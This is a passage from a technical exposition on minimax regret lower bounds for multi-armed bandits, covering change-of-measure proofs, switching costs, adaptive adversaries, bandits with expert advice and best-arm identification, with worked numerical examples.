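With K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, the gap is Δ = 0.015. The nine inferior arms share at most 10,000 pulls, so the least-pulled one gets at most 1,111 on average. The adversary raises that arm's mean by 0.03, which equals the standard error of the mean of 1,111 rewards. The learner therefore has to detect a change of one standard error, and the theorem guarantees a regret of at least 300/26.4, or about 11, on one of the two instances.

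The factor √(K − 1) comes entirely from the choice of arm i. Lecture slides by Koehler (2026) start with a pair of instances chosen in advance, in which only arm 1 or arm 2 can be the best. A learner that knows the pair can spend every round on those two arms. In general, the pull count can then be bounded only by T instead of T/(K − 1), so the gap has to shrink to about 1/√T and the lower bound stays at order √T for any K.

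### What a badly tuned gap does

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound in step 5 is much weaker if the gap is 0.0015 or 0.15 instead of 0.015.

| Gap Δ | Upper bound on the KL divergence | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.005 | 1.9 |
| 0.015 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At the smallest gap, even a learner that never pulls the best arm loses at most 15 under P and 30 under Q.

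The largest gap fails for a different reason. The lower bound is practically zero, yet the actual regret need not be small. Step 2 allows arm i up to 1,111 pulls. Arm i is the least-pulled inferior arm, so if it gets that many, each of the other eight must get at least as many. At a gap of 0.15, the regret under P would then be about 1,500. A learner with low regret must pull arm i far less often, so it has much less information about arm i than step 4 allows for.

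This observation improves the proof. Suppose the regret is at most r on both instances. Under P, the learner then pulls inferior arms at most r/Δ times in total, so arm i gets at most r/((K − 1)Δ) pulls. With this count in place of T/(K − 1), step 5 becomes

2r ≥ (ΔT/4) · exp(−2Δr/(K − 1)).

At Δ = 0.15, the inequality holds only if r is at least about 44. The best gap is now 2√e · √((K − 1)/T), or about 0.10 in the example, and it gives a regret of at least √((K − 1)T)/(4√e), or about 45. The constant is four times the original, but the bound still grows as √((K − 1)T).

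### A good arm drawn at random

Auer and colleagues prove the bound with coin-flip rewards and an adversary who knows nothing about the algorithm. Before play, the adversary draws one of the K arms uniformly at random to be the good arm. The good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε and 0 otherwise, and every other arm is a fair coin. The proof compares these K possible instances with a reference instance that the learner never faces, in which all the arms are fair coins.

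Let n_i be the expected number of pulls of arm i under the reference, so that n_1 + … + n_K = T. When arm i is the good one, the divergence of the reference from that instance is n_i times the divergence between the two coins, −½ ln(1 − 4ε²), which is about 2ε² for small ε. A pull count lies between 0 and T, so by Pinsker's inequality its expectation changes by at most T times the square root of half the total divergence:

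E_i[N_i] ≤ n_i + (T/2) · √(−n_i · ln(1 − 4ε²)),

where E_i is the expectation when arm i is good. The next step averages this inequality over the K arms. The n_i average T/K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots √n_i average at most √(T/K), however unevenly the learner divides its pulls. Each round spent on another arm costs ε, so the average regret is at least

ε · (T − T/K − (T/2) · √(−(T/K) · ln(1 − 4ε²))).

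Auer and colleagues set ε = ¼ min(√(K/T), 1) and obtain a lower bound on regret of (1/20) min(√(KT), T). When there are more arms than rounds, the learner can't try every arm and loses at least 0.05 per round on average.

For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.008. The good arm would get at most 1,000 pulls without its higher payoff, and the higher payoff adds at most 2,500. The learner therefore spends at least 6,500 rounds on other arms, and its regret is at least 51. The constant 1/20 gives a bound of only 16 because it must also hold for two arms, where a learner picks the good arm half the time by chance.

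The √(T ln K) bound for learners that see every reward had left open whether a bandit algorithm's regret could also grow only logarithmically in K. Auer and colleagues' lower bound rules out any guarantee of the form T^α · (ln K)^β with α below 1. When K equals T, the regret is at least T/20, but such a guarantee would fall below any fixed fraction of T for large T.

### Does the adversary need to know the algorithm?

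In the least-pulled-arm proof, the second instance depends on the algorithm. This is allowed because the bound only requires that each algorithm have some bad instance, but the adversary can also choose the instance without knowing the algorithm. It tosses a fair coin, keeps the first instance on heads, and on tails raises the mean reward of an arm drawn at random from the other K − 1. The KL divergence, averaged over the draws, is at most ½. Since exp(−x) is convex, the average of exp(−KL) is at least exp(−½), so the average regret satisfies the same lower bound as before, about 11 in the example.

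The random version bounds average regret, so it also covers adversaries who fix all rewards before play. Choosing the arm after inspecting the algorithm is useful when the prover already knows something about the algorithm. For instance, low regret on a certain class of problems limits the algorithm's pull counts, and the adversary can exploit that.

The two proofs also differ in their constants. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* writes out the random-arm argument for Gaussian rewards and gets a regret of at least √(KT)/8 when the variance is 1 and the range of means is wide enough. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 40. As with coin flips, the constant is small because it has to cover the case of two arms. Choosing the best gap for each K improves the bound to ½ · (1 − 1/K)² · √(KT), or about 128 for the same K and T, compared with 11 from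 the original least-pulled-arm proof. Most of the improvement over that proof comes from counting every round spent on a wrong arm. The least-pulled-arm proof counts regret only when arm 1's share of the rounds falls on the wrong side of one half, and then only for half the rounds.

Koehler's slides combine the two constructions. The reference is again the all-equal instance, but the adversary raises the arm with the fewest expected pulls under the reference instead of a random arm. Every arm is optimal under the reference, so regret there can't contribute to the bound. The proof uses Markov's inequality instead. The chosen arm has at most T/K expected pulls under the reference, so it gets more than 4T/K with probability at most ¼. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then shows that, with constant probability, the arm still gets at most 4T/K pulls after the adversary raises it. When that happens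 and K ≥ 8, the learner spends at least half its rounds on worse arms.

### Which algorithms reach the rate

Audibert and Bubeck (2009), in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, showed that the √(KT) rate is attainable. Their algorithm for stochastic bandits, MOSS, pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. For an arm that has already had s pulls, this estimate is

average reward + √(max(ln(T/(K·s)), 0)/s).

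With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, an arm's bonus is about 0.15 after 100 pulls and reaches zero after 1,000, which is an equal share of the rounds. UCB1, an earlier algorithm of the same kind, keeps a bonus for every arm throughout, and its worst-case regret bound is larger by a factor of order √(ln T).

For adversarial rewards, Audibert and Bubeck removed the extra √(ln K) factor with INF, an algorithm that can use a power function where Exp3 uses an exponential one.

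*Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) reports that kl-UCB++ also matches the rate for a standard class of reward distributions. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, has a guarantee that exceeds √(KT) by a factor of order √(ln K) for Gaussian rewards. The version with a Beta prior has an extra factor of √(ln T). For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, these factors are about 1.5 and 3.

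The constant in front of √(KT) is much less certain than the rate. Audibert and Bubeck prove a constant of 49 for MOSS and state that careful tuning reduces it to 5.7. For one version of INF, they state a constant of 15. In the running example, 49 · √(KT) is about 15,500, more than the 10,000 that any learner could lose, and the tuned constant gives about 1,800. The lower bound for coin-flip rewards is 51. These results determine how minimax regret scales with K and T, but the tuned guarantee is still about 35 times the lower bound. The two-armed case with coin-flip rewards is much better understood, since Vogel gave a precise minimax analysis of it in 1960.

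Reaching the minimax rate also makes an algorithm's behaviour unpredictable. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that the worst-case regret times the largest standard deviation of any arm's pull count is at least a constant times T^(3/2), unless the regret is proportional to T. So if an algorithm has regret of order √(KT), some arm's pull count must have a standard deviation of at least order T/√K between runs on some instance.

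The proof chains together many two-instance comparisons of the kind described earlier. It starts with equal arms and lowers all but one of them in small steps. Over these steps, the expected number of pulls of the lowered arms must fall from at least T/2 to at most T/8. For an algorithm with regret R, this drop must happen within about R/√T steps, so at least one step must change the expected number of pulls sharply.

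### Several optimal arms

The hard families so far have a single best arm. Many real problems have several equally good answers, as when more than one program passes all the tests. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, determine how much this helps a learner that knows the number A of optimal arms but not which ones they are. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is

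(K − A)/√(KA) · √T

for every A from 1 to K − 1 and every T ≥ K. The best earlier guarantee was of order √(KT/A), again up to logarithmic factors. The two nearly agree when optimal arms are rare and differ by a factor of K/(K − A) when they are common. The following values are for 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Optimal arms | Earlier guarantee | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|
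| 1 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 10 | 316 | 285 |
| 50 | 141 | 71 |
| 90 | 105 | 11 |
| 99 | 101 | 1 |

The algorithm behind both guarantees picks a few arms at random and runs MOSS only on those. If 99 of 100 arms are optimal, a sample of two always contains an optimal arm. It contains the bad arm with probability 0.02, and otherwise the regret is zero. The earlier analysis included a regret of order √T in every case, while Ji and colleagues include it only when the sample contains a bad arm.

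When A is at most K/4, the lower bound follows from the least-pulled-arm proof, with sets of A arms in place of single arms. In the first instance, A arms have means Δ above the rest. Of the other arms, the A that the algorithm pulls least together get at most AT/(K − A) pulls on average. The second instance raises the means of these arms by 2Δ. With Δ of order √(K/(AT)), the divergence between the two instances stays bounded, and the regret is of order √(KT/A).

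This argument needs two instances with no optimal arm in common, which is impossible when the number of optimal arms, A, exceeds K/2, because any two sets of A arms then overlap. For example, suppose that 9 of 10 arms are optimal, and that the bad one is arm 3 in the first instance and arm 7 in the second. A learner that always pulls arm 1 has zero regret on both instances, whatever the gap, so it never needs to distinguish them.

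Ji and colleagues construct an instance for every choice of K − A bad arms, so there is still no arm that is good in every instance. They lower the rewards of the chosen arms by Δ and compare each instance with a reference in which all arms are equal. Under the reference, the chosen arms get (K − A)T/K pulls in total, averaged over all the choices. The proof has to show that they still get a similar number after the adversary lowers their rewards.

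Pinsker's inequality is too coarse for this step. With 100 arms, one of them bad, and 10,000 rounds, the bad arm gets 100 pulls on average under the reference. At a gap of 0.01, the divergence is only 0.005, but Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation only by 0.05, so the expected number of pulls could change by up to 500. This bound does not rule out a learner that avoids the bad arm entirely.

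A truncated change of measure avoids the problem because it bounds the count by a factor instead of a difference. If L is the log-likelihood ratio of the reference to the altered instance, then for every threshold γ and every count X between 0 and T,

E_altered[X] ≥ exp(−γ) · (E_reference[X] − T · P_reference(L > γ)).

Ji and colleagues choose Δ = 1/√(T ln K), for which L exceeds 3 with probability at most 1/K². The bad arms then keep at least a fixed fraction of their pulls. Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is at least of order (K − A)/K · √(T/ln K). The theorem leaves out the ln K. The proof doesn't justify this omission, but it doesn't affect the rate up to logarithmic factors.

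Although the expected regret is low, regret differs greatly between runs. Ji and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this guarantee must have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that doesn't vanish as T grows. This happens with the sampling algorithm because most runs have no regret, while the few that include a bad arm have as much as an ordinary bandit problem.

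The learner also has to know A, at least roughly. If an algorithm is nearly optimal for A optimal arms, its regret on some instance with a much smaller number B exceeds the minimax rate for B by a factor of about √(A/B), up to logarithms. With 10,000 arms, for example, an algorithm tuned for 1,000 optimal arms has regret about 10 times the minimax rate on some instance with only 10. When A + B is at most K, the proof uses the fact that an algorithm with low regret on A optimal arms seldom pulls the others. The adversary can therefore raise the rewards of the B least-pulled of those other arms above all the rest, and the algorithm is unlikely to detect the change in time.

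## What more can an adversary do by changing rewards from round to round?

In the K-armed lower bounds, the adversary picks one reward function before play and keeps it for all T rounds. Changing the rewards from round to round would not raise the minimax rate, since INF keeps the regret at order √(KT) even against an adversary that does this. In other problems, an adversary gains a great deal by correlating the rewards of different rounds or by reacting to the learner's choices. Most papers on these problems use losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

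### Regret from luck alone

Suppose the learner chooses among N experts instead of K arms and sees every expert's loss after each round. The adversary flips a fair coin for each expert in each round, and the expert's loss is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Past flips carry no information about the next one, so every learner has an expected loss of T/2. The best expert in hindsight does better. Each expert's total loss has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2, and for large N the lowest of the N totals lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. The expected regret is therefore about

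(√T/2) · √(2 ln N) = √((T/2) ln N).

With 10,000 rounds and 100 experts, the best expert loses about 4,875 in total, so the regret is about 125. The formula gives 152 because it is accurate only for very large N. With a million experts, the regret is about 243 and the formula gives 263. Exponential weights, the full-feedback relative of Exp3, has regret at most √((T/2) ln N) on every sequence of losses. The coin flips therefore give the right constant as well as the right rate when T and N both grow.

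This proof needs no change of measure, because that tool limits how differently a learner can behave on two instances, and here there is only one instance, on which every behaviour has the same expected loss. The regret comes entirely from the comparison with an expert that nobody could have picked out in advance. The pseudo-regret is zero, because no expert is better than another in expectation. To force pseudo-regret, the adversary has to make one expert better in expectation and hide which one, as Dekel and Menon do for two experts.

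The same argument applies to a bandit learner with K arms, but it gives a lower bound of only √((T/2) ln K) instead of √(KT), so it doesn't capture the extra regret caused by limited feedback.

### Minimax duality

A prior is a distribution over complete loss sequences. The Bayesian regret under a prior is the lowest average regret that a learner who knows the prior can achieve. The averaging step shows that the minimax regret is at least the Bayesian regret under any prior. Minimax duality is the theorem that the minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret under the worst prior, so no adversary can force more regret than one that draws its losses from that prior.

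Abernethy and colleagues proved it in 2009 for full feedback, with a learner that picks points from a compact convex set and suffers convex losses. They also showed that the common value, the minimax regret, is the largest difference between two terms over all priors. The first term is the sum over rounds of the smallest expected loss available given the past, and the second is the expected total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For the coin flips, the first term is T/2 and the second is the expected value of the smallest total loss among the experts.

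In 2019 Lattimore and Szepesvári extended the equality to partial feedback, including bandits. Their theorem assumes finitely many actions, a fixed horizon and bounded losses, but does not restrict the signals that the learner observes. Priors on finitely many loss sequences are enough, although there may be no worst prior, only a sequence of priors whose Bayesian regret approaches the minimax value.

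The equality also requires that the learner can randomise. Against a deterministic learner with two experts, the adversary can work out each choice in advance and give the chosen expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T, and the better expert's is at most T/2. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is at least 5,000, while under any prior a learner can keep its average regret below 59.

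Duality also gives upper bounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári showed that the Bayesian regret of a K-armed bandit is at most √(2KT) under every prior, so the minimax regret against an oblivious adversary has the same bound. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds the bound is 447, about a tenth of the 4,700 that follows from Audibert and Bubeck's constant for INF. The argument proves that an algorithm with this guarantee exists but doesn't construct one.

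The theorem's priors are over whole sequences of losses, so losses in different rounds may depend on each other. Independent rounds are enough to get the right rate for the K-armed bandit, but they give a lower bound well below the right rate when changing arms adds to the learner's loss.

### Paying to switch arms

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever it switches arms. Changing a financial adviser, for example, may mean ending one contract and negotiating another. With full feedback, the minimax regret stays at order √(T log K), because the learner can observe every arm's loss without switching. With bandit feedback, it rises to K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This was the first example in which bandit feedback made regret grow faster in T, and not only in the number of arms.

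The upper bound comes from blocking, in which the learner divides the rounds into blocks and plays a single arm throughout each block. With two arms, a million rounds and blocks of 100 rounds, the learner faces a bandit problem with 10,000 rounds and losses of up to 100. By the √(2KT) bound, its regret is at most 100 · √(2 · 2 · 10,000) = 20,000. Switching costs add at most 10,000, for a total of at most 30,000.

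For the lower bound, the adversary has to make long stretches on one arm uninformative. Independent losses don't achieve this, since a learner can pull each arm many times in a row, average the results and find the best arm with K − 1 switches. Dekel and colleagues instead add the same random quantity W_t to every arm's loss in round t:

loss of arm a in round t = ½ + W_t − (ε if a is the good arm, otherwise 0).

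Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. A learner that stays on one arm sees its losses rise and fall with W_t but can't tell whether they include the reduction ε. It can notice the reduction only by changing arms, when the loss jumps by ε on top of the change in W_t.

W_t is hard to choose. If its values are independent, a player who stays on one arm for long enough can average them out and learn the arm's level. If it is an ordinary random walk, each switch gives the player only one noisy observation of ε, but over T rounds the walk drifts about √T times the step size from its start, so the losses leave the permitted range unless the steps are too small to hide ε. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir had obtained the T^(2/3) rate shortly before by allowing losses as large as √T.

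The multi-scale random walk lies between these extremes. Let ρ(t) be t minus the largest power of two that divides t, and let

W_t = W_ρ(t) + fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Round 7 therefore builds on round 6, round 6 on round 4, and round 4 on the starting value 0. Every W_t is the sum of at most ⌊log₂ T⌋ + 1 noise terms, which is 14 for T = 10,000, so a σ of order 1/log T keeps the walk in range.

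To bound the information, compare a reference instance P without a good arm to the instance Q_i in which arm i is good. Given the earlier losses, the loss in round t has the same distribution under both if the learner plays arm i in both of the rounds ρ(t) and t, or in neither. Otherwise the mean shifts by ε, which adds ε²/(2σ²) to the divergence. Such a shift requires a switch to or from arm i between the two rounds, and any one switch falls between ρ(t) and t for at most ⌊log₂ T⌋ + 1 values of t. Hence

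KL(P, Q_i) ≤ ε²/(2σ²) · (⌊log₂ T⌋ + 1) · E_P[number of switches to or from arm i].

Here information grows with the number of switches, rather than the number of pulls as in the ordinary divergence decomposition, and each switch adds to the learner's loss. If the learner switches often enough to find the good arm, the switching cost is of order K/ε², up to logarithms. Otherwise, it loses about ε per round, or εT in total. The two losses are equal when ε is of order (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The exact bound is K^(1/3) · T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T).

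The same construction limits algorithms that ignore switching costs. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α, not counting switching costs, some loss sequence forces it to switch arms about T^(2(1−α)) times. Exp3 has regret of order √T, so on some loss sequence it must switch arms in almost a constant fraction of the rounds.

Whether the logarithm belonged in the rate remained open until Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, determined the minimax regret up to constant factors. It is

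K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

or T if that is smaller. Both earlier bounds were loose. For the lower bound, Gan restarts the walk in K separate blocks and tolerates an occasional loss outside the range, where Dekel and colleagues had kept the entire walk inside with high probability. This permits larger noise, which hides a larger gap.

The upper bound shows that simple blocking wastes information. Gan's learner switches between two arms at a random time within a block and compares the average losses over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds before and after the switch. Each comparison is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the arms, and averaging over the window sizes reduces the noise from changes in loss that both arms share. The learner also makes short detours to a newly drawn arm, more often after a high loss, and these detours offset the correlations within a block.

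Gan's result improves the rate, but with the constants in the proof the improvement has no practical value. For two arms and a million rounds, the proven lower bound is about 11. The new algorithm's guarantee is about 700,000, whereas plain blocking guarantees 30,000. The new guarantee is smaller only when T/K exceeds about 10^645.

In some problems, pulling one arm also reveals the losses of certain others, so the learner gets more than bandit feedback but less than full feedback. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) characterises which of these feedback structures still allow regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when there are switching costs.

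The T^(2/3) rate also appears in problems without switching costs. In a blocking bandit, an arm becomes unavailable for a fixed number of rounds after each pull. Cesa-Bianchi, Honda and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Periodic Strategies in Blocking Bandits* that computing the best sequence of pulls is NP-hard even when all losses are known. No learner can guarantee more than a fraction 1/K of that sequence's reward. They therefore compare the learner with the best periodic schedule, which always earns at least this fraction. The minimax regret against periodic schedules is of order T^(2/3) if all arms have the same blocking time, and it falls to √T with full feedback. Their lower bound shows that blocking bandits are at least as hard as bandits with switching costs.

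### An adversary that reacts

A switching cost is a simple case of an adaptive adversary. The adversary adds 1 to the loss whenever the learner changes arms, so it needs to remember only one round. Dekel and colleagues point out that their lower bound therefore applies to adversaries with bounded memory in general. A 2012 algorithm by Arora, Dekel and Tewari attains the T^(2/3) rate against such adversaries.

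These results use policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing a fixed arm from the start, with the adversary reacting to those plays. With unlimited memory, an adversary can make policy regret proportional to T. Suppose the learner starts with arm 1 with probability at least ½. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the first pull is arm 1 and to 0 otherwise. The learner loses at least (T − 1)/2 on average, though it would have lost nothing by always playing arm 2. Ordinary regret compares the arms on the losses the adversary actually set. After a first pull of arm 1, every arm loses 1 in each later round, so those rounds add nothing to ordinary regret.

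Reacting can also help the adversary under ordinary regret, if the learner has two goals at once. Static regret compares the learner with the best fixed arm, and dynamic regret compares it with the best sequence of arms. Marinov and Zimmert showed in 2021 that no algorithm attains the optimal rates for both against an adaptive adversary. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) proves this even for deterministic losses. Arm 1 always has a loss of ½, while arm 2 has a loss of 1 that occasionally drops to 0. The learner can notice a drop only by pulling arm 2, and each pull before the drop adds an extra loss of ½. Checking often therefore leads to high static regret, while checking rarely leads to high dynamic regret because the learner misses the drops. The adversary raises the loss of arm 2 back to 1 as soon as the learner notices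 the drop, so the learner never makes up the extra loss from checking. An oblivious adversary can't time the change like this, and the paper gives an algorithm that attains both optimal rates against such an adversary when losses are deterministic.

### Bandits with expert advice

A news site may have many rules for matching headlines to visitors and want to do as well as the best rule. In bandits with expert advice, which models this problem, N experts each recommend one of K arms in every round. The learner sees all the recommendations, pulls one arm and observes only that arm's loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the best expert's total loss.

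Auer and colleagues' algorithm Exp4 has regret of order √(TK log N), which Kale improved to √(TK log(N/K)) in 2014. In 2016 Seldin and Lugosi proved a lower bound of order √(TK · log N/log K) and conjectured that this was the true rate. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025), Chase, Ito and Mehalel refuted the conjecture by proving that Kale's rate is optimal if N is at least 2K and T is at least K ln(N/K).

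The difference is clearest when N = K². Then log N/log K equals 2, so the older lower bound is of order √(TK), the same as for a bandit without experts. The new bound is of order √(TK log K), which is larger by a factor of √(log K). With 1,000 arms and a million experts, this factor is √6.9, or about 2.6, and it grows with K.

The proof divides all but one of the experts into k batches of n experts each, where k is about K/2. Each batch has its own two arms, and in every round one of them has loss 0 and the other loss 1. An ordinary expert recommends one of its batch's two arms at random and is right half the time. The adversary may make one batch special by hiding in it an expert that is right with probability ½ + ε. The remaining expert always recommends the remaining arm, whose average loss is ½ − ε/2. This arm is the best choice if no batch is special, so a good learner has to find out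 whether one is.

**From regret to identification.** Counting the spare arm as its own batch, each pull outside the best batch adds at least ε/2 to the regret on average. A learner with regret below εT/1000 therefore makes fewer than T/500 such pulls on average. By Markov's inequality, it makes more than T/4 of them with probability below 0.01. So the batch it pulls most often is the best batch with probability at least 0.99. It remains to show that identifying the best batch takes more than T rounds.

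**One batch.** Pulling either arm of a batch reveals both losses, and with them which of the n experts were right. Let P be the distribution of the data after t pulls when a randomly chosen expert is special, and Q the distribution when none is. For a known expert, the likelihood ratio gains a factor 1 + 2ε for each correct recommendation and 1 − 2ε for each wrong one. The ratio P/Q is the average of these products over the n experts. When a particular expert is special, its own product has mean (1 + 4ε²)^t, while the product of every other expert has mean 1. By Jensen's inequality,

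KL(P, Q) ≤ ln(1 + ((1 + 4ε²)^t − 1)/n).

With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and t = 100, the divergence is at most 0.05, compared with about 2 if the learner knew which expert might be special. As in the coin-flip bound, luck confuses the learner. The special expert gets about 60 out of 100 recommendations right, but the luckiest of 1,000 ordinary experts gets about 66. The divergence stays below 0.1 for the first ln(n/10)/(4ε²) pulls, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is less than ¼. A learner that must be right with probability 0.95 therefore needs at least ln(n/10)/(8ε²) pulls on average when no expert is special.

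**Many batches.** The learner should have to solve this problem afresh for each batch, but it sees every batch's advice before it pulls an arm. If the advice changed every round, the learner could wait until a batch's experts happened to split in an informative way, and pull one of that batch's arms only then. Chase and colleagues prevent this by making the adversary adaptive. It redraws a batch's advice only after the learner has pulled one of that batch's arms and otherwise repeats the old advice, so the learner gains nothing by waiting.

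Suppose a learner could identify the best batch with fewer than k · ln(n/10)/(20ε²) pulls on average when no batch is special. Then some batch would get fewer than ln(n/10)/(20ε²) pulls on average. One could solve the one-batch problem by running this learner with real data for that batch and simulated data for the others. This would use fewer real pulls than the one-batch bound allows, which is a contradiction.

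Chase and colleagues set the gap to ε = √(k ln(n/10)/(100T)). Identification then takes at least 5T rounds on average, so no learner can keep its regret over T rounds below √(Tk ln(n/10))/100,000, which is of order √(TK log(N/K)). The constant is so small that with 1,001 arms, about a million experts and 100 million rounds, the lower bound is only about 5.

Two earlier papers, one by Ito in 2024, obtained the same rate for learners that choose their arm without using the current round's advice. Such learners can't wait for informative advice, so an oblivious adversary is enough to force this rate. Chase and colleagues conjecture that Ito's oblivious adversary also forces this regret on unrestricted learners. If they are wrong, the minimax rate against oblivious adversaries lies between Seldin and Lugosi's bound and Kale's, which differ by a factor of at most order √(log K).

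### Rare failures and small losses

A bound on expected regret permits occasional disasters. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore studied in 2016 what an algorithm can guarantee with probability 1 − δ, and showed that the regret in such a guarantee must be of order √(KT log(1/δ)) if T is large enough. The least-pulled-arm proof shows where the extra factor comes from. With Gaussian rewards of variance 1, the divergence in that proof is at most 2Δ²T/(K − 1). Suppose the adversary raises the gap Δ until this equals ln(1/δ). By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the learner still favours the wrong arm with probability at least δ/4 on one of the two instances, and it then loses at least

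ΔT/2 = ½ · √((K − 1) · T · ln(1/δ)/2).

For 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is a loss of 228 with probability at least 0.0025. Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3 with more cautious estimates, has a guarantee of order √(KT log(K/δ)), so the lower bound has the right dependence on δ.

This calculation includes only the gaps between means. Random noise could still make the learner's arm turn out as good as the best arm. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prevent this by giving all the arms the same noise in each round, much as the multi-scale walk does. A single arm is then best in every round, yet the minimax rate for bandits stays the same. A learner with full feedback would find that arm almost at once.

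The bound can also be refined for easy loss sequences, where the total loss L* of the best arm is much smaller than T. The learner can then hope for a regret of order √(KL*) instead of √(KT). With 10 arms, a million rounds and L* = 1,000, these are 100 and about 3,200, ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on √(KL*) in general, which is easy to prove using an adversary that changes the losses over time. The adversary plays the hard K-armed instance for the first 2L* rounds and then sets all losses to zero. The best arm's total loss is about L*, and the regret from the first phase is of order √(KL*).

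Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved a lower bound of this order in 2016, but for ten years the regret bound of every explicit algorithm had an extra logarithmic factor. In 2020, Bubeck and Sellke used minimax duality to show that a better algorithm exists for a learner that knows T and a bound on L*, but they did not construct it. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that has regret of order √(KL*) + K and does not need to know T or a bound on L*. The algorithm adapts its learning rate to the losses observed so far. It also pulls unpromising arms less often than earlier algorithms of its type, because these arms contribute far more to the noise in its estimates than to its losses.

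### Instances that differ only in chosen rounds

When rewards change over time, two instances can agree in most rounds and differ in a few. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, state the change of measure for this case and have checked their main results with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose that two instances differ only in the rewards of arm a, and only in a set S of rounds fixed in advance. In those rounds the arm's rewards are Bernoulli with mean u under P and mean v under Q. Then

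KL(P, Q) = E_P[number of pulls of arm a in rounds of S] · kl(u, v).

Pulls of arm a in other rounds contribute nothing.

In best-arm identification, the learner has n rounds to explore and must then name the arm with the highest total reward. Suppose arm 1 has mean 0.50, and the adversary picks an arm with mean 0.40 that the learner seldom pulls in the first half. With fixed reward distributions, the adversary would have to raise this arm's mean above 0.50 to make it the best, which a learner could detect fairly easily. With changing rewards, the adversary only has to raise the mean to 0.42 in the first half. In the second half, it gives the chosen arm a reward of 0.09 in every round and all other arms a reward of 0. The chosen arm's total, divided by the number of first-half rounds, is then 0.49 if its first-half mean is 0.40 and 0.51 if that mean is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for arm 1. Second-half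 rewards are the same in both instances, so only first-half pulls help the learner tell them apart. Each of those pulls gives the learner about a thirtieth of the information that it would if the mean had to rise from 0.40 to 0.51.

As a result, the gap Δ₁ between the two best arms determines the difficulty, however bad the other arms look at first. On some reward sequence, any learner's probability of error is at least of order exp(−32nΔ₁²/K). The proof assumes at least 4,096 arms, though this assumption is probably not essential. Picking arms uniformly at random gives an error probability that shrinks at the same exponential rate, apart from the constant in the exponent, so no strategy does much better in the worst case.

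Uniform sampling is wasteful, however, if the rewards come from fixed distributions and most arms are clearly bad. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, in general, no single learner can be optimal for both stochastic and adversarial rewards. They compare two instances. In the stochastic one, a rarely pulled arm is slightly better than arm 1 throughout. In the adversarial one, the same arm is much worse at first and then follows the stochastic instance, with the early phase just long enough to leave arm 1 with the highest total reward. The learner can tell the two instances apart only by pulling the rarely pulled arm during the early phase. A learner that is almost never wrong on the stochastic instance will therefore name the wrong arm on some adversarial sequence with probability at least 1/16.

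The number of extra rounds a learner needs to be robust depends on the gaps. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 arms whose gaps grow like the square root of their rank, the number of rounds needed is proportional to about 3,200 for a learner that can rely on fixed distributions, 22,600 for one that must also withstand an adversary, and 160,000 for uniform sampling. When all the gaps are equal, the three numbers are the same. The paper's algorithm, P1, pulls the arm that currently ranks k-th with probability proportional to 1/k and matches the lower bound for robust learners up to logarithmic factors.

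## What is needed when comparing two reward functions is not enough?

Most of the proofs so far compare a reference instance with one alternative at a time. This gives the right rate for K arms, where the learner has to find a single good arm, but it gives too small a bound when the learner has to learn many things at once.

The standard example is the linear bandit. Each action is a vector a with d coordinates, and its mean reward is the inner product

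⟨a, θ⟩ = a_1·θ_1 + … + a_d·θ_d,

where θ is an unknown vector. A news site could describe each headline by d features, for instance, and assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to the chance of a click. The learner observes the mean reward plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so each round gives it a single number that depends on all d unknowns. Unless stated otherwise, the actions below are all vectors with coordinates between −1 and 1. The best action then has 1 wherever θ is positive and −1 wherever θ is negative. The running example has d = 20 and T = 10,000.

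### How far two instances go

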